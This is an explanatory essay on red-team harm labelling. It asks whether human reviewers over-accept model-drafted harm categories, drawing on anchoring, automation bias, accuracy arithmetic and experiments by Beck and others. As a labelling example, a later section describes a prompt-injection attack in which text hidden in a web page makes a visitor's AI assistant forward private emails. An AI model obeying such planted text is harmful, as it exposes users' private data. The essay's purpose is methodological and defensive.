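# Do Human Reviewers Over-Accept the Harm Labels a Model Suggests?

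## How red-team attacks get their harm labels

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points before somebody hostile does. With a language model, the attackers write prompts, by hand or with a program, that push the model towards harmful answers, and the developers then change the model so that it gives fewer of them. A campaign can produce thousands of recorded attacks. These have to be sorted by type of harm, because developers train safety filters on the sorted attacks and use the counts to judge where a model goes wrong. In many recent projects, a language model first proposes a harm category for each attack, or a name for each group of similar attacks, and a person then approves or corrects the proposal. The value of this review depends on how readily the person accepts a wrong proposal and whether they notice a harm that the model missed.

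### Transcripts and codebooks

The basic record of an attack is a transcript of the conversation between attacker and model. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that 324 paid crowdworkers made on models of the AI company Anthropic between November 2021 and June 2022. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. Each record also includes the attacker's short description of the plan, the attacker's own rating of its success from 0 to 4, the size and type of the model, and an automatic harmlessness score. None of these fields identifies the kind of harm.

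A harm label names the kind of harm an attack involves. Suppose an attacker asks a model for a message that pretends to be from a bank and tells an elderly customer to confirm her card details by phone, and the model writes it. A labeller might file the transcript under "fraud". Whether that label is right, or the only one that applies, depends on the codebook, which lists and defines the categories labellers can choose from.

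Codebooks vary widely in how detailed they are. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) labels a set of harmful Arabic prompts using the hazard list of the industry consortium MLCommons, which has twelve categories, each defined in a sentence or so. Fraud falls under "non-violent crimes", with theft and property damage. The privacy category covers answers that reveal personal information, and the bank message only asks for some, so a strict reader would leave that label off. Nothing in the list concerns the victim's age. By contrast, *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidelines at TikTok have dozens of items and tens of thousands of words, with 17 sub-categories for sexually suggestive videos alone.

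A codebook also limits which harms people find. Ganguli and colleagues drew up 20 topic tags from published lists of harms, industry moderation rules and their 100 most harmful conversations, but their reviewers still often used "Other". The team concluded that no fixed set of tags was likely to be comprehensive. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of red-teaming practitioners, describes the same limit before labelling begins. Practitioners who reused a dataset also adopted its categories and overlooked risks outside them.

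### Why a model writes the first label

Labelling attacks by hand takes a long time. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks, had three reviewers tag each of 1,000 transcripts, about 3 per cent of the collection, and left the rest untagged. Chen and colleagues put the time for a person to label one short video at 35 to 80 seconds. If a transcript takes a minute, reading Ganguli's whole collection once would take about 650 hours, and three independent readings would take nearly 2,000. Newer collections are far larger. *DT-Guard* (2026), which describes a safety filter, starts from 1,918,565 items, including red-team conversations. At the same pace, one person would need about sixteen working years to read them all. The team had a language model, GLM-5.1, label the items, then used rounds of voting and expert verification.

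Those hours compare with under two seconds per video for Chen and colleagues' simplest labelling model and 10 to 30 seconds for their slowest. Their guidelines also often change monthly, and human labellers must be retrained after each change before they can produce new labels.

Using models to label harm can also spare people from reading harmful text. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for automated safety testing, notes that such text tires and burdens its readers, especially people from marginalised groups, whose knowledge of such harm makes them valuable labellers. The burden can be light, though. Ganguli and colleagues let reviewers preview a transcript and skip it, and the 49 survey responses they collected averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4 for feeling upset. Cost is probably the stronger motive. *SafeRBench* (2025), a test set for reasoning models, reports using GPT-3.5 as a cheap annotator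 because there were 24,750 harmful queries to sort.

### From transcript to approved label

Once the transcripts are in, a team can label them one at a time or group them first.

In the one-at-a-time version, a labelling model receives the codebook with a transcript, the request alone or the answer alone, and returns a category. This category is the draft label, which a model proposes before a person has judged the item. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes such a procedure. It sampled 500 prompts from each of several attack collections and had the model under test answer every prompt three times. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, then assigned each prompt to a hazard category or marked it safe, and judged each conversation safe or unsafe. An unsafe verdict counted as a successful attack. The category therefore applies only to the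 request, while the verdict covers the whole exchange. If the attacked model had refused to write the bank message, the request would still be a request for fraud, but the attack would have failed.

Grouping starts with a program that turns each transcript into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then looks for dense patches of embeddings. Ganguli and colleagues reduced their embeddings to a two-dimensional map and labeled its themes by hand. They found, among others, a group of 916 attempts to extract personal information and a small group about animal abuse. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), an algorithm sorted one batch of successful attack queries into 14 topic clusters and a second batch with more successes into 24 narrower ones. The minimum cluster size was 15, so if only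 nine attacks in a batch prey on elderly people, they cannot form their own cluster, and no reviewer will see a name for them. People used to write the cluster names, but a language model can now draft them from a sample of each cluster's members.

A reviewer then sees the draft and accepts, changes or adds to it. This review takes one of three forms, each with a different result for the bank message.

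*Confirming one label.* The reviewer sees the transcript with the draft label "fraud" and either accepts it or picks another. Accepting is correct, since the message is fraud. If the message also targets vulnerable people and the codebook has a category for that, the second harm goes unrecorded, even though the reviewer made no mistake in the task as posed.

*Correcting a set of labels.* Here a transcript may carry several labels. If the draft contains only "fraud" when another label also applies, accepting it is now an error. To correct the draft, the reviewer has to add a label it doesn't suggest, which means checking the transcript against the whole codebook. That is nearly as much work as labeling without a draft.

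*Approving a cluster name or a category list.* The program has grouped the bank message with sixty fake invoices, parcel notices and lottery wins, and the model has named the group "financial scam messages". The reviewer reads the name and perhaps five of the transcripts, and the name fits all five. Approving it also labels the 56 transcripts the reviewer has not opened. If the team then uses its cluster names as the codebook for the next campaign, that codebook will have no way to record the victim's age.

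A reviewer who approves a model's suggested label may have read closely and agreed, sensibly trusted a model that is usually right, or drifted towards the first answer they saw, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The approval looks the same in the data in all three cases. Distinguishing them requires blind labels, which people give without seeing the model's suggestion.

### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

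A small example illustrates the four measures that labelling studies use most. Careful readers judge 20 out of 100 attacks to be fraud. A model marks 10 of the 100 as fraud, and 8 of those are among the readers' 20.

Precision is the share of the model's fraud labels that are right, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the real fraud cases that the model found, here 8 of 20, or 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. Here it is 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / (0.80 + 0.40), or about 0.53.

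Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, corrected for chance. The model and the readers agree on 86 of the 100 attacks (8 that both call fraud and 78 that neither does). But because fraud is rare, two labellers who assigned labels at random, at the same rates of 10 and 20 per cent, would agree on 74 on average. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance, which gives (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance and can be used with more than two labellers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) uses Cohen's kappa to compare eight automatic judges of attack success with human labels.

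Recall matters as well as precision when people review a model's draft labels. When Chen and colleagues gave their labelling model the full guidelines in a single prompt, its precision on sexually suggestive videos was 96.5 per cent and its recall 22.1 per cent. A reviewer who checked only the flagged videos would have found almost nothing to correct and missed nearly four in five violations.

### Who labelled, and what they saw

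For the 2022 Anthropic data, three reviewers recruited on the freelance platform Upwork read each sampled transcript, rated the attack's success and chose up to two of the 20 tags. The paper describes no model suggestions at that step, so the tags count as blind labels. Agreement on the success rating was modest, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale. It reached 0.55 at best, when the team reduced the scale to success or failure and left out the attacker's own rating. Any effect of model suggestions would be in addition to this disagreement among unaided reviewers.

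*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) documents the newer arrangement, used here to build a Polish dataset for training safety filters. A language model generated harmful questions by combining Llama Guard's risk categories with a list of attack styles, and several other models answered them. Llama Guard then labelled questions and answers separately, using its codebook of 14 hazards. Three annotators with professional experience of assessing model output reviewed and re-annotated these labels on more than 7,000 items. All three judged the first 100 items, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, which the team considered high enough for them to work individually after that.

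The classifier's draft labels shaped the task as well as the answers. When the team first looked through the drafts, they noticed that 99 per cent carried a single hazard, and they adopted the rule that every item gets only the most fitting label. Under that rule, the bank message would have been labelled only "non-violent crimes". Krasnodębska and colleagues defend the rule because each of their examples had one dominant hazard. That may well be true of questions generated from one list of hazards. But the 99 per cent figure counts what the classifier proposed, and a classifier that tends to stop at one label would produce the same figure on attacks that involve two.

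Indirect evidence suggests that the three annotators did not simply accept the draft labels. The team later tested Llama Guard 3 against the finished labels on a balanced set of 900 items. Its F1 was 0.84 for telling safe from unsafe, but only 0.46 for the hazard categories (averaged over the categories, so that rare ones weigh as much as common ones). If the drafts came from the same version of the classifier, which seems likely, the annotators must have changed many of the categories. Scores against the finished labels can't show how many wrong drafts they missed, because a wrong draft that survived review counts as a correct answer.

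Abdelnasser and colleagues used a classifier called Qwen3Guard to assign provisional categories to one part of their Arabic collection, a set of attack prompts that came without any. Expert annotators then reviewed every prompt together with its assigned category. They found at least one consistent mismatch, in which prompts labelled "politically sensitive topics" belonged under defamation by the MLCommons definitions. The team also dropped specialised advice, such as unqualified medical or legal guidance, from the codebook because automatic classifiers could not reliably tell whether a disclaimer made an answer safe.

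Human review was more limited in *SafeRBench*. After GPT-3.5 had given each query a preliminary category and risk level, annotators filtered the queries, removed duplicates and made targeted checks, and five reviewers cross-checked random samples. The published set has 1,128 queries, balanced across categories and risk levels. If the balancing relied on GPT-3.5's categories, as the order of the steps suggests, a wrong preliminary label could affect whether a query stayed in the set to be checked, as well as how it was labeled.

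## When accepting a model's label is an error

Krasnodębska's annotators kept some of Llama Guard's hazard labels and changed others, and the dataset doesn't show why they kept the ones they did. They would have chosen many of those labels without the suggestion. In other cases the suggestion may have changed their choice, which could be a mistake or good judgment, depending on how much reason the annotator had to trust the classifier.

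### Anchoring and automation bias

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that people often estimate an unknown quantity by adjusting an initial value, and that they usually adjust too little. People who start from different values therefore reach different estimates, each too close to its starting value. Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring. In one test, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

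The wheel's number was plainly random, so nobody had a reason to move towards it, but a draft label usually carries real information. A reviewer can't settle halfway between "fraud" and "privacy", so anchoring on labels shows up as a change in how often people choose the category they saw first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes this as a pull towards the first option, especially if it is plausible. A nearly correct label, such as "privacy" on the fake bank message, is probably harder to resist than an absurd one.

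The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses an older definition, in which the machine's cue replaces careful looking. A person then follows wrong advice, or misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. With draft labels, the second error is overlooking a category the model left out.

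People can show this bias without thinking highly of the machine. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, and half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the instruments were always right but that the aid sometimes erred. The aid made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. Yet they guessed that its recommendations were right only 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94.

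An experimenter can separate anchoring from automation bias by keeping the suggestion the same and changing what people believe about its origin. Schroeder and colleagues did this with 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, which crowdworkers tagged from a codebook of 20 themes. One group saw GPT-4's tags after the words "Suggested tags", and another saw them after "Suggested tags from AI". The two groups adopted the tags at similar rates. That fits anchoring better than automation bias, although some people in the first group may well have guessed that a program had written the list.

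### Warranted trust and learning

A reviewer may also accept a draft for a good reason. Suppose she knows from earlier checks that the model's fraud labels are right 98 times in 100, and that her own quick readings are right 90 times in 100. She is right to accept a fraud draft that she only slightly doubts. Two in a hundred fraud drafts will still be wrong, and accepting them will put errors in the record even though her judgment was sound. Trusting the model's label is warranted when her evidence makes it more likely to be right than her own.

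In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and find that ten used a cruder rule, which counted every accepted wrong suggestion as over-reliance and every rejected correct one as under-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this rule confuses how much a person should trust the model overall with whether she can spot its errors. They instead compare her with an ideal reviewer who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. Among the items where her own label differs from the model's, she over-relies if she sides with the model more often than the ideal reviewer would.

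A reviewer whose trust in the model is warranted readily accepts its labels in categories where it does well and checks them in categories where it does badly. An anchored reviewer leans towards the suggested label regardless of how well the model does in that category.

Learning is hard to distinguish from anchoring. A new reviewer who sees fifty good drafts may learn where the codebook separates fraud from privacy, and her labels then move towards the model's because she has improved. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether this happened in their experiment. Most groups with suggestions felt that they understood the task better, but the failure rate on the built-in comprehension questions, 11.6 per cent overall, did not change significantly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models use the output of security software, cites research in which people who received fluent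 AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

Removing the model's suggested labels would show whether a reviewer has learned the codebook or is anchoring to the suggestions. If she has learned it, she will still label well on transcripts without a suggestion, where she has nothing to anchor to. Her labels on those transcripts should be compared with experts' labels as well as the model's, since she may also have learned the model's misreadings.

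### Comparing reviewed labels with blind ones

A high acceptance rate is compatible with all of these explanations. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer accepts 95 per cent of its labels. A careless reviewer might accept 97 per cent, which looks almost the same. Raees and Papangelis point out that two popular statistics, how often people agree with the model and how often they switch to its answer, don't account for whether the model was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's own first answer already matched the model's.

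The useful test compares how often people choose the model's label when they see it and when they don't. In the New York experiment, when annotators could not see GPT-4's suggested tags, a majority of the five working on each excerpt chose 40 per cent of them. When annotators saw the suggestions, that figure was 81 to 87 per cent, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Showing the suggestions therefore raised the figure by at least 41 points, an effect a team could not have measured if it had recorded only the second figure.

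In a hypothetical red-team campaign where the right labels are known, a model drafts labels for 1,000 attacks and gets 200 wrong. One group of people labels the attacks without seeing the drafts, for comparison with a second group that reviews the drafts.

| | Attacks | Blind label matches draft | Reviewer accepts draft | Right labels, blind | Right labels, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
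| Draft right | 800 | 750 | 780 | 750 | 780 |
| Draft wrong | 200 | 30 | 120 | 150 | 75 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 900 | 900 | 855 |

Reviewers accept 900 drafts, or 90 per cent. Unaided people would have given the same label to 780 of the attacks, so the drafts shifted 120 labels. Thirty of those shifts were helpful, because the draft was right, and 90 were harmful. Accuracy falls from 90 per cent without the drafts to 85.5 per cent with them. A team without blind labels would see only that its reviewers had improved on the model's 80 per cent, and would conclude that the review was working.

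Guo and colleagues' approach can show why reviewers lost accuracy. If reviewers never abandon a draft they would have agreed with unaided, the draft and the blind label differ on 220 attacks. The model is right on 50 of these, the person on 150, and neither on 20. A reviewer who always knew which side to take would finish with 950 right labels. (Their own benchmark is less demanding, since its ideal reviewer has only the information on hand.) The reviewers in the example sided with the model 120 times. Had they chosen those 120 attacks as well as possible, they would still have given up 50 right labels and finished with 900. They finished with 855, so they lost 50 right labels by siding with the model too often and another 45 by siding with it on the wrong attacks. Telling reviewers how accurate the model is may reduce the first loss, but the second calls for closer reading.

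### How accurate the model must be

Let g be the gain in accuracy when the draft is right, and h the loss when it is wrong. In the example, right drafts raise the number of correct labels from 750 to 780 out of 800, so g is 30/800, or 0.0375. Wrong drafts lower it from 150 to 75 out of 200, so h is 75/200, or 0.375. The loss of 75 correct labels is smaller than the 90 harmful shifts because 15 of those attacks would have had a wrong label either way.

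If the model is right on a share p of attacks, showing its drafts changes accuracy by

g × p − h × (1 − p).

At p = 0.8 this gives 0.030 − 0.075, the fall of 4.5 points. The change is positive only when

p > h / (g + h) = 0.375 / 0.4125, or about 91 per cent.

A wrong draft lowers reviewers' accuracy ten times as much as a right one raises it, so drafts help overall only if the model is right more than ten times for every time it is wrong, or about 91 per cent of the time. Even if reviewers accepted every right draft, that figure would fall only to about 86 per cent, because unaided people already label 750 of those 800 attacks correctly, which caps g at 0.0625.

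Experiments on other tasks give quite different values. In Skitka's experiment, the aid prompted correctly on 88 of 100 events. On those 88, students with the aid responded correctly 83.03 times on average and students without it 71.85 times, so g is 0.13. Their overall scores were 88.67 and 83.68, so on the other 12 events the aided group must have got about 5.6 right and the unaided group about 11.8, which makes h about 0.52. At these values an aid breaks even when it is right on around 80 per cent of events, so this one, at 88 per cent, helped. The true h is probably lower, because the errors Skitka scored on half of those 12 events were possible only with an aid.

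Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous medicine on the list. Without software alerts, the students missed the dangerous medicine in 49 per cent of cases and wrongly withheld a particular safe one in 7 per cent. Correct alerts cut these errors to 8 and 5 per cent. Wrong alerts, which missed the dangerous medicine and flagged the safe one, raised them to 78 and 64 per cent. If both errors count equally, the gain from a correct alert, g, is 0.43 errors per patient and the harm from a wrong one, h, is 0.86, so alerts reduce total errors when they are right more than about two thirds of the time. This threshold is much lower than in the red-team example, mainly because the students made many errors without alerts, so correct alerts could prevent more of them.

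Harm labelling could resemble either case. Most people recognise a plain fraud without help, so a model's suggested label adds little. With a rulebook as long as TikTok's, reviewers working alone may label so poorly that a model with 75 per cent accuracy improves their labels.

The loss on wrong drafts also depends on the effort of checking and on the reviewer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in the Loop* that people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when each correction meant extra work. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists were right on 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced radiologists.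 If the two sets of images were equally hard, the drop in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions equals g + h, which is about 0.60 for the inexperienced group and 0.37 for the very experienced group.

Replacing the model changes both rates again. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on a system more after it has performed well. Suppose the red team switches to a model that is right on 92 per cent of attacks, just above the old break-even, and the reviewers become less careful, raising h to 0.5. The break-even is now 93 per cent, so the better model's drafts do slight harm. If the reviewers also accept every right draft, the break-even falls to 89 per cent and the drafts help. A better model's remaining mistakes may also fall on hard attacks that unaided people get wrong too, so accepting those mistakes would lose fewer right labels. A team therefore needs to measure g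 and h again for each new model.

### Attacks with no agreed label

The arithmetic so far works only if somebody can determine the right label, and perhaps nobody can for borderline or novel harms. Suppose an attacker asks for text to hide in a web page so that a visitor's AI assistant will forward the visitor's private emails. Ten careful readers who see no suggested label might split, with five choosing "privacy", three "non-violent crimes" and two "Other". Suppose instead that a model suggests "privacy" and nine of ten reviewers accept it. Nobody could point to a mistake by any of them, but the record would show near agreement on an attack that divides careful readers. It would also lack the two votes for "Other", which might have prompted the team to add a category.

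The same difficulty arose with the New York codebook, where agreement between unaided annotators was low to medium. A majority of an excerpt's annotators applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 excerpts when they worked blind, and to 19 when they had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Nobody can prove that four is the true count, but the increase is real, and it moved the theme from the least common personal motive for vaccination to a tie for second.

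Without right labels, g and h have no meaning, but the shift is still meaningful. Where blind readers mostly agree, a team can take their majority label as the reference and calculate accuracy against it. Where they split, the spread of blind labels is a better reference. In the email example, the drafts changed a 5-3-2 split to 9-1-0, moving four of the ten votes. That shift may matter little to a safety filter that has to give each attack a single category, but it removes evidence a team needs to decide whether its codebook covers new kinds of attack.

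### The case for following a better-informed model

If the model applies the codebook better than the reviewers do, a shift towards its labels is arguably an improvement rather than a bias. A model can take in the full guidelines for every transcript, while a person on her three-hundredth transcript of the day works from memory. Tversky and Kahneman themselves called mental shortcuts usually effective. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled what short texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, also gives direct evidence that models catch things people miss. Annotators worked through more than 10,000 instances, and an expert then reviewed a set chosen for disagreements with the model. The model had been right in several cases, including an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which the annotators had not marked as a sign of a vegetarian speaker.

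That evidence exists only because the annotators gave their first labels before they saw the model's. Had they started from the drafts, their labels would have tended to match the model's where it was right and in many cases where it was wrong, leaving the expert few disagreements to examine. So a team may be right to welcome the shift, but it has to use blind labels to show that the shift is an improvement. Schroeder and colleagues also argue that researchers who rely on assisted labels need grounds for thinking the model is more correct than people, which is hard to establish on subjective tasks.

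Showing that reviewers are wrong to accept a model's labels requires labels from people who haven't seen the model's, the model's own labels, and an expert who decides between them without knowing which is which. The expert should also see some items on which the two agree, because people and the model can make the same mistake. The result may differ by category. On the Arabic prompts where Qwen3Guard mislabelled defamation as political sensitivity, moving towards the model's labels would have made reviewers less accurate, however well it labelled the rest.

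### Estimating the shift from a random blind sample

A team can estimate the shift without labelling everything twice. Before review begins, it draws a random sample of transcripts and has people from the same pool of reviewers label them without seeing the drafts. The remaining transcripts go through ordinary review. The estimated shift is the share of reviewed labels that match the draft minus the share of blind labels that match it. The sample has to be random because if staff pick short or easy transcripts for blind labelling, the two shares will differ for reasons unrelated to the drafts.

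Call the blind share b, from n transcripts, and the reviewed share r, from m transcripts. A simple 95 per cent margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √( b(1 − b)/n + r(1 − r)/m ).

With 200 of the 1,000 invented attacks labelled blind, b = 0.78 and r = 0.90, the margin is 6 points. The team would report a shift of 12 points, give or take 6, which is enough to rule out chance. At a minute per transcript, the blind labelling would take a little over three hours. In a larger campaign, halving the margin would take about four times as many blind labels.

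Finding out whether the shift did harm takes more work, because someone must also establish the right labels. Even if an expert panel settled all 1,000, the estimated fall in accuracy would be 4.5 points, with a margin of error of 4.8, so the team could not quite rule out that the drafts made no difference. Labelling half the collection blind would reduce the margin to 4.1. The break-even is even harder to estimate. A blind sample of 200 contains only about 40 wrong drafts, so h could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.53, while g could be anywhere from zero to 0.08. Those ranges allow a break-even from about 75 per cent to nearly 100.

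Experimenters more often have each person label an item first, then see the model's answer and revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review worked this way. The method shows when each person switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the model's advice, or from a wrong answer to a right one. But *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding first among the measures that reduce over-reliance, so people who label first will probably shift less than people in ordinary review. A team measuring how its usual process affects its labels should keep the blind sample separate. To learn more from a fixed number of blind labels, it can sample more heavily where it expects wrong drafts, such as in categories where the model has done badly before, then weight the results back to the proportions of the whole collection.

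## Wrong labels that reviewers leave standing

Once a team knows the right labels, it can count the two mistakes that reviewers make with drafts. Undercorrection is the share of wrong drafts that they accept, and overcorrection is the share of right drafts that they reject:

undercorrection = wrong drafts accepted / all wrong drafts

overcorrection = right drafts rejected / all right drafts

In the invented campaign of 1,000 attacks, reviewers accepted 120 of the 200 wrong drafts and rejected 20 of the 800 right ones. Their undercorrection was therefore 60 per cent and their overcorrection 2.5 per cent. If w is the share of drafts that are wrong, the share of drafts that reviewers handle correctly is

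1 − w × undercorrection − (1 − w) × overcorrection,

here 1 − 0.12 − 0.02, or 86 per cent. The share of right labels at the end is slightly lower, at 85.5 per cent, because reviewers replaced five of the wrong drafts with another wrong label.

Undercorrection differs from anchoring. On 30 of the 200 wrong drafts, an unaided person would have chosen the same wrong label, so 15 of the 60 percentage points of undercorrection would remain even if nobody had seen a draft. Only a blind group can separate the two effects. Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment with 2,784 people, which supplies most of the numbers below, had no blind group.

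### Why a checker lets errors through

Survey researchers met this problem before language models existed. When people answer a question in their own words, a coder assigns each answer to a category, and a second coder may check the result. If the checker sees the first coder's choice, the procedure is called dependent verification, and checkers miss errors. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, looked for the mental processes responsible, hoping to improve the procedure without paying for a second coder who works blind. Beck and colleagues applied four principles from that work to AI-generated drafts.

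The first reason reviewers leave wrong labels standing is to save effort. People avoid mental work where they can, and accepting a suggested label is nearly always less work than replacing it. A reviewer can accept "fraud" with one click, but to reject it she has to look through a dozen or more categories and choose another.

People also rely on rules of thumb. A reviewer who finds that the first few drafts are good may conclude that the model is reliable and read later drafts less closely.

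Liking a source, finding it familiar or seeing it as competent can also override reasoning. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI may give its drafts the benefit of the doubt.

The last principle is that people expect a system's output to follow some logic. If a model has labelled the fake bank message "privacy", a reviewer may assume the label had a reason behind it, notice the request for card details, and mistake an arbitrary error for a considered judgment. Beck and colleagues didn't test this principle because they had no way to observe what participants expected of the system. They turned the other three into hypotheses, added a fourth that a bonus would counteract the shortcuts, and registered all four in advance.

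### Ten tables of emissions figures

Companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions in tables, usually split into direct emissions (Scope 1), emissions from purchased electricity (Scope 2) and other emissions along the value chain (Scope 3). Each participant, a US resident on the crowdworking site Prolific, saw ten such tables. Each table came with a statement that, for example, the company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020 were 533 according to the AI, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written these statements by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that a language model had made on similar tables, and they had experts' answers to score against.

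The experiment crossed three conditions and randomly assigned participants to the eight resulting groups. Half had to type in the right value whenever they marked a draft as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. On the first three tables, half saw only right drafts and half saw only wrong ones. Half learned before they began that the most accurate tenth would earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee. Everyone then saw the same seven tables in random order, four with wrong drafts and three with right ones. The researchers scored only those seven.

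About a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation, in what looked like an unrelated survey. The other 1,554 joined later, because too few of the people surveyed came back.

### What the cost of correcting did

People who had to type in the correct value for each error marked fewer drafts as wrong than people who only had to mark errors. They left more errors standing, as the effort principle predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct drafts. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the other group, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). In the regression, which adjusts for other differences between participants, accuracy was the same in both groups.

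A requirement that made people miss more errors did not lower their accuracy, because it also led them to change fewer correct drafts. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), the dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, gives the regression coefficients. Averaged over the other conditions, they imply that the requirement lowered overcorrection by roughly 7 percentage points and raised undercorrection by roughly 5. These changes almost cancel out because there were three correct drafts and four wrong ones.

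The two extra points in the raw comparison probably come from the extra time people spent on the task when they had to supply corrections, which Beck reports. The regression holds time constant, so it removes any accuracy people gained by working more slowly. The raw comparison is more useful for a team deciding whether to require corrections, because the extra time is an effect of the requirement. The effect on accuracy is tiny in both analyses.

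Discouraging corrections could be less benign in red teaming, where the mix of drafts is different. More than half of the scored drafts in the experiment were wrong, and people often rejected right ones, so there was plenty of overcorrection to reduce. Reviewers in the invented campaign reject only 20 right drafts in 1,000 attacks. Discouraging changes can prevent at most those 20 errors, while every 5-point rise in undercorrection leaves another ten wrong drafts in place. Someone still has to replace a harm label that has been marked wrong, but Beck and colleagues suggest having different people judge and correct the drafts, so that whoever judges a draft does no extra work by rejecting it.

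### First impressions, bonuses and attitudes

The accuracy of the first three drafts made no measurable difference to how people treated the next seven, even when the researchers left out participants who had given the same answer on all ten tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't shift, or may have checked every table afresh. But a reviewer who has accepted 300 good harm labels in a row has much more reason to relax than someone who has seen three good drafts, and a ten-table task can't show how she will treat the next label.

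The bonus had no meaningful effect either. It was small, and nine in ten participants could expect not to receive it. In the dissertation's regression, people who were offered the bonus and also had to supply corrections seemed to change even fewer drafts. I would not rely on this result, because it is one of several interactions that Beck tested, and the later version of the paper reports that adding interactions changed nothing important. The journal version, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), still concludes that neither the bonus nor the early drafts mattered.

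Attitudes to AI did matter. Participants who were more favourable to it accepted more wrong drafts and were less accurate overall. Sceptics rejected more of both the correct and the wrong drafts, but were more accurate overall because they caught more of the errors. In the dissertation's regression, being at or above the median in favourability raised the odds of accepting a wrong draft by about 38 per cent. If a sceptic misses 30 wrong drafts in 100, a similar person with a favourable view would miss about 37. People who had never taken the survey behaved much like the favourable group, and a team that simply posted the job would recruit people like them.

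The dissertation's table doesn't support Beck and colleagues' claim that attitudes are the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The gap in undercorrection between Black and Asian participants is more than twice as large as the gap by attitude, and the gap between the fastest quarter of participants and the slower half is about twice as large. The later version divides attitudes more finely, which may change the ranking. Nobody assigned participants their attitudes at random, so scepticism may stand in for something else, such as experience with AI errors. Hiring sceptics might therefore help a red team even if making its current reviewers more sceptical does not.

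Across all participants, time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy, but the fastest quarter did clearly worse than the other three quarters, which hardly differed from one another. People did not slow down when a draft was wrong, spending 54 seconds on those tables and 55 seconds on the others.

### Slips people caught and rules they missed

How often participants caught an error depended far more on its type than on any of the three conditions. They caught 82 per cent of the drafts with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of those that gave a real value from the wrong cell, for another year or scope. They caught only 31 per cent when the value was in the right place but broke one of the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. The rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen.

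If each of the four wrong drafts contained a different type of error, these rates imply undercorrection of about a third overall, half of it from the rule error. Overcorrection also works out at about a third, mostly because of one table from the phone company BlackBerry. Its draft was right, but only 21 per cent of participants accepted it. To recognise that it was right, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, one based on the contracts a company has signed and the other on the local grid average.

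The BlackBerry result is hard to explain as anchoring, because most people moved away from the draft. A simpler explanation for both difficult tables is that participants read each table in the way that seemed natural to them, accepted the draft if it fitted that reading, and rejected it if it didn't. On the rule error, the natural reading matched the wrong draft. Many of the people who accepted that draft would probably have given the same wrong answer without it, though the experiment can't confirm this without a blind group. If so, the most dangerous drafts are those in which the model misreads a rule the same way the reviewer does.

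### German students and pandemic tweets

An earlier experiment, by a team led by a different Beck, gives a more favourable picture of reviewers. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 social science students sorted tweets about the pandemic by whether they supported government measures, opposed them, mentioned them neutrally or had nothing to do with them. Seven students worked without suggested labels. Seven saw suggestions from a language model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The last seven also saw suggestions from this model, but it was retrained on each student's own labels during the second of two rounds.

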